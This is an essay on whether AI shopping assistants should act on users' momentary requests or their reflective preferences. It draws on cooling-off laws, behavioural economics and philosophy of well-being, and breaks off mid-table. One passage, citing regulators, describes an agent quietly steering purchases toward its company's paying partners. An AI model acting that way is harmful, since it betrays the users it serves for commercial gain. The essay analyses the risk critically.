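# Should AI Assistants Serve Momentary Wants or Reflective Preferences? Lessons from Cooling-Off Periods

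## The question, and what a cooling-off period is

A cooling-off period is a time set by law in which a person can reconsider a decision, before or after it takes effect. Legislators have applied cooling-off periods to gun purchases, sterilisations, divorces and online sales, because people sometimes choose in haste or anger what they would not choose when calm. The same problem now arises for AI assistants, which answer questions, give advice and can increasingly act for people. An assistant with access to a user's bank card may receive a request that conflicts with its record of what the user wanted at another time. Its developers have to decide whether it should follow the request or the record, and decades of experience with cooling-off periods are relevant to that decision.

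### A flight at 1 a.m.

Suppose a user has a quarrel and, at 1 a.m., tells an assistant to buy a non-refundable flight for 640 euros. A week earlier the user had mentioned to the same assistant that they were saving money. The assistant can complete the purchase within a minute.

Regulators already expect requests of this kind. William Malcolm, a director at the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees data protection, said in the ICO's *AI'll get that* (2026) that personal agents could be paying for goods and booking flights. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, cites an estimate that AI agents could handle 10 to 20 percent of e-commerce transactions in 2030. In March 2026 agents were still limited. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reported in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that early shopping agents could search, compare and start simple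 actions, with the user confirming.

The assistant could comply. That would serve the user best if in the morning they still want to travel, but they would lose the 640 euros if they have changed their mind.

The assistant could also comply in a way the user can reverse, by holding the fare or choosing a ticket that can be cancelled. US federal regulations (eCFR) require an airline either to hold a reservation at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment or to let the passenger cancel within 24 hours without penalty, as long as the passenger books at least a week before departure. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-hour reservation requirement* covers foreign carriers as well as American ones. If the airline allows cancellation, the assistant could buy the ticket at once and raise the matter again the next morning. But a person who has just quarrelled may well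 want to leave the next day, and the rule doesn't apply to a flight that soon.

Asking the user to confirm takes almost no effort. Busch suggests that the law might require an agent to get renewed human confirmation above a certain transaction value, and 640 euros could plausibly exceed it. But the answer comes from the same person in the same mood. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also review evidence that the preferences people state depend partly on how they are asked. In a classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment when its description gave the chance of survival rather than the equivalent chance of death. The same user at 1 a.m. could answer "Shall I book it?" and "Do you want to spend your savings on this?" differently.

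A delay would postpone the purchase until, say, 9 a.m. This gives the mood time to pass, but the fare could rise overnight, and a user with a good reason to leave would lose hours. It matters a lot whether the user can decline the delay. *Reflective Computing* (2026), a review of technologies that support reflection, recommends pauses that people can decline, so that slowing down remains their choice.

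A reminder adds information instead of time. The assistant mentions last week's remark about saving and then does what the user says. The assistant could also refuse, but the user can still buy the ticket on the airline's website, so a refusal mainly takes away the assistant's help. Refusing because the trip would be bad for the user is close to hard paternalism, which overrides an informed and voluntary choice for the chooser's own good. A reminder is closer to soft paternalism, which interferes only to make sure that a choice is informed and voluntary.

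The assistant has little evidence for choosing among these. People who are saving money still buy flights. The quarrel may make the trip a mistake, or it may be the reason the user needs to be somewhere else by evening. An assistant that treated every late and angry request as a lapse would fail the users with the most urgent reasons.

### Wants, preferences and agents

The flight is the user's momentary want, which is what a person chooses or asks for at the time of acting, whatever they would say later. A reflective preference, or considered preference, is what the person favours after time, information and calm thought. The two often coincide. When they differ, two common causes are present bias, which is giving extra weight to what happens now compared with everything later, and projection bias, which is overestimating how closely one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones.

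Last week's remark about saving is fairly weak evidence of a reflective preference, because the user made it at a particular moment too, perhaps just after opening a credit-card bill. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a paper on how users' evaluations of language models change, draws on psychological research in which people's on-the-spot judgements differ systematically from those they form after reflection, after new information or after living with the results. For the flight, these three later judgements could also differ from one another. After a night's sleep, the user may regret the booking. If they learn that the same seat costs 300 euros on Thursday, they may want to go, but later. After they have made the trip and ended the quarrel, they may think it the best 640 euros they spent all year.

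Reflection does not always favour restraint either. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, goals that guide the choice of means, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Saving money is a goal, while being someone who turns up for their family is an identity commitment that might count in favour of the flight.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions on the user's behalf, in one or more domains and in line with the user's expectations. An agent, in this definition, is something that perceives its environment and acts on it autonomously in pursuit of a goal. The paper's example is an assistant that books a dinner reservation. It asks about cuisine, location and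 time, checks the user's calendar, searches the web, presents options and submits the restaurant's booking form. In looser everyday usage, people also call a system that only answers and advises an assistant, and they use "agent" for one that takes actions such as buying.

Gabriel and colleagues chose not to include moral criteria in their definition, such as a requirement that an assistant promote the user's well-being, partly because reasonable people disagree about which goals assistants may pursue. That leaves the user's expectations as the standard. In the flight case, those expectations can conflict, because the user expects a ticket and may also expect an assistant with a memory to use what it remembers.

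### Three devices and when they act

Cooling-off periods come in two forms. A waiting period runs before an act, and the person cannot complete the act until the period ends. A withdrawal right runs after the act and lets a consumer cancel a contract without giving a reason. Self-binding starts much earlier, when a person restricts their own later choices.

| Device | When it acts | Legal or regulated example | Counterpart for the flight |
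|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Before the act takes effect | Several US states make gun buyers wait | The assistant holds the order until 9 a.m. |
| Withdrawal right | After the contract | EU consumers can cancel many online purchases within fourteen days | The assistant buys a ticket that the user can cancel until the next night |
| Self-binding | Well before the temptation | Gamblers can exclude themselves from casinos | Last month the user set a rule: no purchases over 300 euros between midnight and 7 a.m. |

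*Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann, 2025) lists guns, abortion, sterilisation, marriage, divorce and adoption as areas where governments have imposed waiting periods. These laws put time between the choice and the act. Someone who files for divorce has usually made up their mind by the time the waiting period begins, so the wait mainly gives them a chance to back out.

Grossmann's experiment distinguishes time to think before a first decision from time to revise it afterward. Players choose how many of 25 boxes to open. Each box is worth 20 dollars, but one wipes out all their winnings. In one version, players learn the rules and must wait a day before choosing. In another, they choose at once and may revise the choice the next day, before any box is opened. Grossmann asked a representative sample of Americans to cap the number of boxes players could open. They expected players with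 more time to take less risk, yet they did not set a looser cap for players who had to wait, or who could revise, than for players who decided on the spot. At least in this game, people who made rules for others did not accept time to think as a substitute for a firm limit.

The devices require different things of the people they protect. A waiting period takes no effort, but everybody has to wait. A withdrawal right lets the buyer have the goods immediately, but it helps only those who notice a mistake and act in time, and it is no use for a flight that has already left. Self-binding requires the person to foresee the temptation.

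Designers can also combine a waiting period with a self-imposed rule. *Early decisions* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2005) described a purchase card on which smokers would set their own limits, such as one pack a day. A smoker could raise the limit later, but by default the change would take effect only after three days. Software agents suit such schemes well because the user configures the agent before it buys anything. Busch sees this shifting the focus of consumer regulation from the moment of contract to the moment when a consumer configures the agent.

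The user said they wanted to save but gave the assistant no authority to enforce that goal, so the remark is not self-binding. If they had said "don't let me buy flights at night", the assistant would have two conflicting instructions from the same person, and it could defend holding the order on the grounds that it was following the earlier one.

### Why the legal record is useful evidence

Assistants with authority to spend money are too new to have much of a record, but cooling-off laws have a long one. Legislators had to decide how long a wait should last and which acts it should cover, and researchers could then study what people did. Researchers can also compare places with different laws. For example, the US federal government imposes no waiting period on gun purchases, while several states do. Grossmann cites studies of waiting periods for guns, abortion and divorce, as well as work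 on consumers' rights to cancel. The people affected were making real decisions, often serious ones, so their behavior is better evidence than survey answers about what people think they would regret.

A rule that sounds sensible can do harm, so its effects need to be measured. Beshears and colleagues consider limiting cigarette sales to one hour a day. People trying to quit would rarely be able to buy on impulse, but the rule would inconvenience smokers who are content to keep smoking. Some quitters might stockpile cigarettes and smoke more, and a small black market might develop among friends. The economists therefore wanted to test such proposals in small-scale experiments.

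They also warn in a footnote that it is not obvious which set of preferences an analyst should use to weigh costs and benefits. The same difficulty arises throughout the legal record. Researchers can measure how many buyers changed their minds during a wait, but they need a further argument to show that the buyers' second thoughts were better than their first.

### Where the analogy is weak

Much of the law on cancelling purchases protects buyers from sellers, who may pressure customers on the doorstep or describe goods that customers cannot inspect. The pressure on the user at 1 a.m. came from a quarrel rather than a seller. Waiting periods for marriage or divorce are a closer match in this respect because they address a person's own haste, so findings about them may carry over better than findings about sales tactics.

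A statute also applies to everyone within its scope, so a mandatory wait, as Grossmann points out, delays people who have already thought the matter through as much as anyone else. *Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003) argues for "asymmetric paternalism", meaning rules that help people prone to error and place little burden on everyone else. By Grossmann's account, waiting periods do not meet this standard.

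An assistant might manage this better, since it could question the 1 a.m. flight purchase and let through, without comment, a ticket the same user had been planning for a month. Legislators know nothing about the individual buyer, whereas an agent may have access to the user's purchasing history, calendar, playlists and email, as Busch notes. But the assistant can guess wrong, and users cannot look up its guesses beforehand as they can look up a statute. A user whose assistant stalls can also buy the ticket elsewhere, much as Beshears and colleagues expected smokers to borrow cigarettes from friends, so an assistant's delay may be both less burdensome and less effective than a legal one.

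Unlike a legislature, the company behind the assistant might earn a commission on the flight. Busch warns that a business which runs an agent while selling its own products, or promoting those of paying partners, has an incentive to steer purchases towards them, and that consumers can rarely see enough of how the agent decides to notice. The Competition and Markets Authority lists the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant", and adds in *Agentic AI and consumers* that finer personalisation could make steering less visible. A commission would give the company a reason to have the assistant book the flight immediately at 1 a.m. A deal with a rival airline could make a delay profitable too, if the assistant then offered the rival's fare. Evidence that a legal delay helps people is therefore weak evidence that a delay designed by a company with something to sell would help them.

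## Why people want one thing now and another later

Whether a night's delay would help the user who wants the 640-euro flight depends on why they might feel differently in the morning. At 1 a.m. they may be giving too much weight to the relief of getting away. They may also be assuming they will be as angry next week as they are tonight. Or the decision may be sound, and they will change their mind because the fare drops or because they slept badly. Economists have formal models of both mistakes, and a delay has a different effect in each.

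### Present bias

In the standard economic model, people may value the future less than the present, but at a constant rate. Each period of waiting multiplies the value of a reward by δ (delta), a number at or slightly below 1. Ainslie notes in *"Eyes open" self-control* that people who follow this rule value things consistently over time unless they learn something new. Someone who decides on Monday not to buy something on Friday will still not want to buy it when Friday comes.

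Often they do want it on Friday. The beta-delta model accounts for this with one more number, β (beta):

Value today = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the pleasure or pain a person feels now, u₁ is what they will feel one period later, and so on. A β below 1 reduces the weight of all later feelings by the same proportion, whether they come tomorrow or next year. When β equals 1, the formula reduces to the standard model.

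Suppose a buyer with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1 is considering a purchase that brings pleasure worth 110 at once and costs worth 140 later. On the spot, the buyer discounts the costs to 0.7 × 140 = 98, which is less than 110, and so makes the purchase. A week beforehand, the pleasure and the costs are both in the future, so β applies to both. The pleasure is then worth 77 and the costs 98, and the buyer would decide against the purchase. The decision reverses even though the purchase is the same and the buyer has learned nothing in between. With these amounts, any β below about 0.79 (110 divided by 140) produces the reversal.

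A week's wait between order and delivery would stop this buyer, who would compare 77 with 98 when ordering. But suppose the buyer can instead reserve the goods without obligation, and must come back a week later to confirm and collect them. When they return, they are comparing 110 with 98 again, and they confirm. So if present bias is the problem, a delay does very little unless it comes between the final decision and the reward. A buyer who foresees this may want to commit in advance.

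The model only partly explains the flight. It fits better if the plane leaves at 6 a.m., because escape is almost immediate. If the plane leaves in ten days, the trip and most of the regret about the money are both in the future, so β discounts both and present bias gives the user little reason to book tonight.

Many tests of present bias ask people to choose between sums of money, such as $100 now or $110 in four weeks, and then $100 in 26 weeks or $110 in 30. A present-biased person takes the smaller sum more readily when it is available now. Several experiments have found this pattern and others have not. Jang (2024), in *Inconsistencies in Consumer Intertemporal Decisions and Marketplace Inferences*, reports that it appears reliably only when the researcher delays both payments substantially, for example by months. This is hard to reconcile with the beta-delta model. Most people in a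 2020 study by Hershfield and Maglio placed the end of "the present" less than a day away, so under the model a delay of a few days should be enough. Jang proposes that people divide their finances into periods of their own, and that they are more impatient when the two payments fall in different periods than when both fall in the same one. Six studies that Jang published with Oleg Urminsky in 2023 support this account.

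Money is a poor stand-in for pleasure, though, because someone who receives $100 today need not spend it today. *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) used tedious work instead. Participants divided tasks between two dates, first in advance and then again once the first date had arrived. The paper found considerably more present bias in these choices than in a companion experiment with money, where it found very little. The evidence for β is therefore better for things people experience on the day, such as work or food, than for payments, so it would support a cooling-off rule for late-night takeaways more strongly than one for investments.

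### Projection bias

A person with projection bias knows roughly how their tastes will change but underestimates by how much. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned this into a formula. The satisfaction u that a person gets from consuming c depends on their state s, such as how hungry or cold they are. Someone now in state s′ who tries to predict their satisfaction in state s arrives at a mixture:

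Predicted u(c, s) = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

The weight α ranges from 0, where the prediction is accurate, to 1, where the person assumes their tastes will not change.

Bushong (2025), in the lecture course *Behavioral Economics*, illustrates this with a coat, which is worth more to a person who is cold. Suppose that wearing the coat is worth 6 euros on a freezing day and 2 euros on a mild one, and that the winter will have 10 freezing days and 30 mild ones. The coat is then worth 10 × 6 + 30 × 2 = 120 euros. A shopper with an α of 0.5 who orders on a freezing day values the freezing days correctly but values each mild day at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 euros. They put the coat at 180 euros and buy it at a price of 150, which is more than it is worth. On a mild day, the same shopper undervalues the freezing days, also at 4 euros each, and puts the coat at 100 euros. If it costs 110, they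 don't buy it, even though it is worth more than that.

Unlike present bias, projection bias can therefore make people buy too little as well as too much. Loewenstein and colleagues show that it leads to too much buying overall when people have many chances to buy and cannot easily undo a purchase. A shopper who wrongly leaves the coat on a mild day can come back for it, but one who wrongly buys it on a freezing day is stuck with it. They also argue that projection bias explains impulse purchases of durable goods better than present bias does. Present bias better fits purchases like potato chips, where the pleasure is immediate and the damage comes from repetition. A tent gives most of its pleasure over years, so there is little immediate reward for present bias to inflate.

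Real behaviour often fits both. In a study of three New England health clubs by DellaVigna and Malmendier, members on a flat monthly fee ended up paying $17 a visit, although they could have paid $10 a visit without a membership. They may have joined to force themselves to exercise and then lacked the self-control to go. Or they signed up on an enthusiastic day and expected the enthusiasm to last. (Their slowness to cancel looks more like present bias.)

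Under projection bias, a delay helps if the person's state changes before the delay ends. The shopper who has to confirm the coat order on a mild day will value the coat at 100 instead of 180 and cancel. If the cold spell lasts all week, a three-day wait won't help. The necessary wait therefore depends on how long the state lasts, which may be one night for a quarrel and can be months for a depression.

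Even after the state has changed, the shopper still has to guess how satisfying the product will be. Michel and Stenzel's *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies* (2019) compares a rule that makes buyers confirm after a wait with a right to return the product. In their model, buyers confirm based on how satisfied they expect to be, but decide about a return once the product has arrived and they know its actual value. Michel and Stenzel find that neither rule is always better for consumers, even though returns let buyers decide with better information, because the seller adjusts its prices. Under a waiting rule, only people who feel keen both times confirm at a high price, which shrinks the market and gives the seller a reason to charge less and sell to everyone. Under a return right, the seller may do better by selling only to keen buyers and charging them the product's full value.

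Owning something also changes how much a person wants it. In an experiment with coffee mugs that Loewenstein and colleagues review, owners asked an average of $6.37 to part with a mug, while non-owners offered $1.85. The non-owners guessed that owners would charge only $4.39. Someone who orders a jacket thinking they can always send it back may similarly underestimate how attached they will become to it.

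### Hot and cold

Hunger, anger, fear, craving and sexual arousal change what people want within minutes, and people are bad at predicting these changes. The economist George Loewenstein calls this an empathy gap, because people struggle to imagine themselves in another state much as they do to imagine being someone else. People in a hot state, such as anger, neglect what they will want when calm, and people in a cold state underestimate how strongly a hot one will move them. In one of Loewenstein's experiments, participants chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who had tried it and become curious.

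People who are craving something can also misjudge how much they will want it later. In a study of people receiving buprenorphine, a treatment for heroin addiction, researchers offered patients a choice between extra medication and extra cash at a visit five days later. Patients who chose just before their current dose valued the future dose almost twice as highly as those who chose just after it, even though their craving that morning had little bearing on how they would feel in five days.

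Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested both directions on 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. They offered each employee a free snack, and asked them to choose fruit or junk food for delivery a week later. Some chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry, and others just after lunch. Delivery was set for one of those same two times, which made four groups of 50. The table gives the share of each group that chose junk food.

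| | For delivery when hungry | For delivery after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose while hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose after lunch | 56% | 26% |

If the employees whose hunger would be the same both times show what people really want, the true difference between being hungry and being full is 52 points (78 percent versus 26 percent). The hungry employees anticipated 36 points of it and the full ones 30, so both groups allowed for the change but not by enough, as the projection-bias formula predicts. But the researchers varied the time of day rather than hunger itself, so late-afternoon tiredness could account for some of the result.

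A week later, the researchers returned at the agreed time and let everyone choose again, this time for a snack to eat immediately. People took far more junk food than they had chosen in advance. Projection bias alone can't explain that. Going by the table, it would have raised the overall share of junk food only from about 50 percent to 52, since the people who had underestimated their hunger would nearly cancel out those who had overestimated it. Present bias predicts a large shift towards junk food, and the shift came after people had a full week to reconsider.

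Practice does not seem to correct the error. People have been hungry thousands of times and still mispredict it. In another experiment, participants made offers for an object over five rounds and gradually learned how much its owner wanted. When the researchers switched to a new object of similar value, the participants started too low again. People do seem to know about the problem in general, since they advise each other not to shop on an empty stomach.

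Waiting until the anger has passed would remove the hot-to-cold gap for the user at 1 a.m., but it could also create a cold-to-hot gap. At breakfast, the user may underestimate how bad the night was and how bad the next one will be if they stay.

### Buying for today's weather

Laboratory snacks are cheap, so economists have also looked for the same error in ordinary shopping. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied records of mail-order purchases of cold-weather items. If buyers predicted their future tastes well, ordering a coat on a cold day should not make them more likely to return it. Yet when the temperature on the order date was 30°F (about 17°C) lower, the probability of a return was 3.95 percent higher. A model fitted to the orders put α at around 0.5, which means that buyers' predictions lay about halfway between their present tastes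 and their future ones. A bias of this size can have a small effect on returns because many buyers would keep the coat anyway, and the bias changes the outcome only in close cases.

Another possible explanation is that cold days attract people who are only mildly interested in a coat and who return more of what they buy whatever the weather.

*The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (Busse, Pope and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 40 million vehicle transactions and found that sales of convertibles and four-wheel-drive cars depended heavily on the weather at the time of purchase. A car lasts for years, so the weather that day has very little bearing on how useful it will be. Projection bias may explain the pattern, but sunshine may instead simply draw attention to a convertible's folding roof.

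A later study of household appliances, *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables*, strengthens the case for attention as an explanation. Shops sold more air conditioners on hot days and fewer tumble dryers on hot, windy ones. Weather had no effect on sales of appliances that are equally useful in any weather, which rules out a general urge to shop in the heat. Buyers of air conditioners also searched less on hotter days, and the extra sales were of less efficient models. The study attributes these patterns to memory and attention. Buying on a hot day may be partly sensible, since an air conditioner, unlike a coat ordered by post, can be used that evening, but searching less and choosing a less efficient model are harder to justify.

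If attention is the cause, reminding people of the cooler months might help as much as making them wait. A reminder could also reduce projection bias. In a study by Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, healthy people predicted life with a serious medical condition more accurately after the researchers prompted them to think about how people adapt.

### Changing one's mind without a mistake

A reversal doesn't prove either bias. The simplest alternative explanation is new information, as when the user wakes up to find the same seat for 300 euros. Even a clear-headed person who expects to learn something by morning has a reason to wait or to pay a little for the option to cancel. A delay helps them only if the information arrives before the delay ends.

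People's wants also change because their circumstances do. Someone the user quarrelled with may apologise, or a user who has booked a flight may lose their job. The booking was reasonable when they made it, and a right to cancel protects them against bad luck by passing some of the cost to the airline. A waiting period before the booking would help only if they lost the job during it.

Tastes can change for good reasons too, through experience or with age. The choice itself can also change them. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences were weak or uncertain. So a buyer who keeps the coat may grow to like it because they bought it, and a buyer who had to wait might have been just as content without it. When someone barely prefers one option to another, a slight change in mood can reverse their decision. Such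 a reversal matters little, and a delay mostly wastes time.

Finally, the later judgement may be the distorted one. A user who books a holiday in good spirits and wants to cancel it in a low mood on Monday is projecting too. Moods can change even the most serious preferences. In a study of 168 cancer patients in end-of-life care, the will to live, measured on a 100-point scale, fluctuated by an average of 30 percent within twelve hours and by more than 60 percent within thirty days. Someone in a passing low mood may use a chance to reconsider to undo a good decision, so it would be better to wait again before the cancellation takes effect.

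Researchers can separate these causes by comparing many decisions. People return coats that don't fit whatever the weather was when they ordered them, so sizing can't easily explain a link between returns and the temperature on the order date. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest a similar test for savings. A present-biased household saves less than it planned whether it is getting richer or poorer, whereas one with projection bias saves less than planned as its wealth grows and more as its wealth shrinks. An assistant can't make such a comparison from a single cancelled flight. If it had seen the same user book in anger and cancel when calm five times, it would have better grounds for suspecting a bias, provided it had also kept track of the angry bookings the user was glad to have made.

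## Which of a person's preferences should count

An assistant that sees a user make bookings when angry and cancel them when calm could learn that the user's wants reverse, and perhaps why. To decide which want to serve, it also needs a standard for when a preference deserves weight. Many philosophers have proposed that a preference counts for more if the person would still hold it after reflection. They disagree about what reflection means, and critics doubt that reflection always gives a single answer or that its answer always deserves more weight than an impulse.

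The first argument for reflective preferences is that people sometimes want things only because they are mistaken. The essay *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy. The puppy is really a robot that feels nothing, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. Similarly, a user might want a 640-euro flight to visit their sister only because they don't know she is away.

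### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires to do things from second-order desires about one's own desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving, while a willing addict has the same craving and is happy to act on it. Frankfurt also described a "wanton", who has no view on which desire to act on. The unwilling addict's will isn't free because it is not the will they want to have, according to Pomona College's course notes on Frankfurt.

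Frankfurt idealises the person very little. He looks only at how they regard their own desires, without giving them extra facts or extra time. If the user at 1 a.m. is thinking "I hate that I always run away", they don't want to act on the desire to fly, and the assistant has a reason to bring up the savings. If they are proud of walking out when someone treats them badly, they fully endorse the desire to fly, however late it is. But a user may want to be thrifty and also want to be someone who walks out. Frankfurt allows for such conflicts between second-order desires, and when they occur the assistant still doesn't know which desire to serve.

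Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are only more desires. A person could be a wanton about those too, and adding a third order would not solve the problem. Frankfurt's paper had suggested that a person can identify decisively with one desire, a commitment that "resounds" through all the higher levels, as a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) puts it. Watson thought it arbitrary to stop there. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, reports that Frankfurt came to regard his account of decisive commitment as "terribly obscure". Frankfurt later appealed to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of restlessness or resistance. A user who books the flight and then lies awake arguing with themselves isn't satisfied in this sense. But people also stop resisting when they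 are exhausted, as a user booking at 1 a.m. probably is.

### A better-informed version of the user

Other accounts count the preferences a person would have with more information. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls tied a person's good to the plan they would choose with "deliberative rationality", meaning that they knew the relevant facts, reasoned without error, pictured what it would be like to carry out each plan, and chose the one that best fulfilled their more fundamental desires. Rawls thought people should stop deliberating when the likely improvement to the plan was no longer worth the effort, and that someone who has deliberated well has no reason to blame themselves if things turn out badly. On this account, the user would picture both the trip and the months of saving it would undo, and ask which matters more to them. For 640 euros, ten minutes of this may be enough,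 and Rawls's account doesn't require a night's delay if the user can think clearly now.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt tested desires rather than plans. He considered a desire rational if it survives what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. The user would imagine, several times, landing at breakfast time, tired and still angry, and then seeing next month's bank statement. If the urge to fly faded, it would be irrational in Brandt's sense. Brandt accepted that some desires acquired in early childhood are so deep that no amount of information would remove them, and that these count as rational even if they began with a mistake. A user who learned as a child to flee from raised voices might still want the flight after going over the facts twenty times.

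Peter Railton's version distinguishes an actual person, A, from A+, who is A with full knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, unlimited powers of imagination and flawless reasoning about means and ends. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's actual situation. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post, quotes this definition from his *Moral Realism* (1986).

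Railton needed this second step because idealising people changes what they have reason to want. A+ knows every fare, so it has no wish to look one up, but the user may badly need to. A+ is also calm, so it doesn't need a night's sleep to cool off. But as an advisor, A+ takes the user's ignorance and anger into account. It would also know how the quarrel will end and whether the fare will drop. If staying meant six more hours of shouting, A+ could well want the user to take the flight, even though A+ itself would feel no urge to escape.

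### Is there one informed viewpoint?

No assistant can consult A+, and some critics think there is no single A+ to consult. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), J. David Velleman argues against Brandt that the same fact can move a person differently depending on how they represent it, and that any fact can be vividly represented in many ways. The user can think of 640 euros as a number, as part of the new kitchen they are saving for, or as the price of one quiet weekend. Each is accurate, and "full information" doesn't determine which one the user should have in mind when choosing.

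Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), doubted that one person could hold all the information. To know what a life is like from the inside, someone needs the character of the person living it, and nobody can be both timid and fearless. A being who managed it would be so unlike the user that the user could reasonably ask why its wishes should matter to them.

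Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also concluded that the approach is unworkable. If the advisor samples the user's possible lives one after another, it can't experience those that depend on ignorance of the alternatives. For example, someone who has already lived in a big city can't find out what it is like to spend a whole life in a closed religious community, knowing nothing else. If the advisor instead forgets each life before starting the next and remembers them all at the end, it has to compare memories from selves who judged by different standards, and it has no obvious standard of its own. Sobel added that an advisor used to perfect knowledge might see an ordinary life much as people see severe brain damage, and might not want the user to go on living it.

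These objections are most serious for choices between whole lives. The user with the 640-euro flight has probably travelled before and has probably also stayed at home after a quarrel, so they can compare the two without becoming someone else. *One-step hypothetical preferences*, a forum post on how an AI system might estimate what people want, similarly keeps the idealisation small. It considers how a person would react to one short prompt, such as a friend's question or a problem they had never thought about, with no other such prompt before it. The person stays recognisably themselves, which answers most of Rosati's worry. Velleman's worry remains because, according to the post, reactions are likely to differ with the phrasing and timing of the prompt. A defender of informed preferences could accept this and say that one option is better for the user only if every reasonable way of informing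 them favours it, although the account would then give fewer answers.

### When the impulse is wiser

In *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000), Nomy Arpaly described Emily, who has always believed she should take a doctorate in chemistry. During the programme she grows restless and sad for good reasons, since the work doesn't suit her, but she never puts those reasons together. One day she quits on impulse and thinks she is being weak. Arpaly argued that Emily acts more rationally by quitting than by following her considered judgement, because her feelings respond to evidence that her deliberation has missed. Arpaly also discussed Huckleberry Finn, who fails to turn in Jim, a man escaping slavery, although he sincerely believes he ought to.

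The flight could be a case like Emily's. Perhaps this is the user's twentieth quarrel in a year, and they explained away each of the earlier ones by the next morning. At 1 a.m., they may finally be reacting to all twenty quarrels.

Rawls or Railton could reply that Emily's judgement was never fully informed. If she had seen how badly the work suited her, she would have approved of quitting, so an ideal advisor would have endorsed her impulse to quit. This reply defends the theory, but an assistant can only talk to the actual Emily, who says calmly and on several occasions that she wants to finish her doctorate. Her statements are evidence of what she would want if she knew more, and so is her unhappiness. Emily's case doesn't show that impulses are reliable in general, and Arpaly didn't claim that they are.

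People may differ even on whether calm judgements have more authority. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "meta-preferences" for preferences about which preferences to have. Theories of idealised preferences usually require rational reflection, full information, time and freedom from pressure. The paper points out that these requirements are also meta-preferences, and that some people may feel their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives. It also cites research in which emotional decisions were more consistent than unemotional ones. An assistant that always favoured what this user wants in the morning would be imposing a meta-preference that the user might not share.

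However, Franklin and colleagues warn in a footnote that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. A user who would mildly like to be thriftier but desperately wants to see their mother should probably book the trip. People also have preferences about how their preferences change. The user might be glad to change their mind after a night's sleep, but resent changing it because the assistant had made the booking page slow and confusing.

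### Choices that change the chooser

Now suppose the ticket is one-way and the user means to emigrate. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that reflection fails for such choices. The experience may be epistemically transformative, meaning that a person can learn what it is like only by having it. It may also be personally transformative, meaning that it changes what they care about. The standard way to choose rationally is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. The user can't do that without knowing the values, and they can't learn them by thinking for another night. Paul suggested that people instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

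Other philosophers think people can learn the value of such a choice from those who have already made it. The user could ask a hundred emigrants how it went. Paul replies that an average over other people doesn't tell the user how their own life would feel. Mathony and Messerli compared people's predictions of their happiness after transformative and ordinary events, and found that they were wrong at about the same rate for both. If that is right, the results of transformative choices may be no harder to predict than those of many choices people make without alarm.

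Reuter and Messerli argued in *Transformative Decisions* (2018) that a person can sometimes choose without knowing how the experience will feel. Suppose a user is deciding whether to move abroad for a job, and gives the job 55 percent of the weight, closeness to family 30 percent and the feel of daily life there 15 percent. The job is entirely a reason to go, and family is entirely a reason to stay. Even if the unknown 15 percent also favors staying, staying scores 0.45 and going scores 0.55. The method gives no answer when the unknown part has enough weight to change the result. The user's weights could also change after the move, if they miss their family more than they expected.

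Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that even an assistant with years of a person's emails and messages can't fill the gap. His example is a system that predicts whether someone will value being a parent, partly from how many baby videos they watch. The viewing history is the person's own, but it can't predict this without a general rule linking it to the value of parenthood, and that rule comes from other people. A rule drawn only from the person's own past would concern other choices, since they have never had a child. Villiger also doubts that questioning a digital twin that had "become a parent" would help more than talking to an actual parent who used to be similar to the user. His argument is weaker against a user who wants a good forecast and doesn't mind where it comes from, although that user would still have to decide whether it should satisfy the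 preferences they have now or those they would have afterwards.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposed taking a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves value. The method also applies to the return flight. The values in this table are invented.

| | Value of flying | Value of saving | Weights that favour tonight | Weights that favour tomorrow |
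|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week | 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 a.m. | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Next morning | 4 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Flying, weighted** | | | **6.1** | **4.4** |
| **Saving, weighted** | | | **3.2** | **4.5** |

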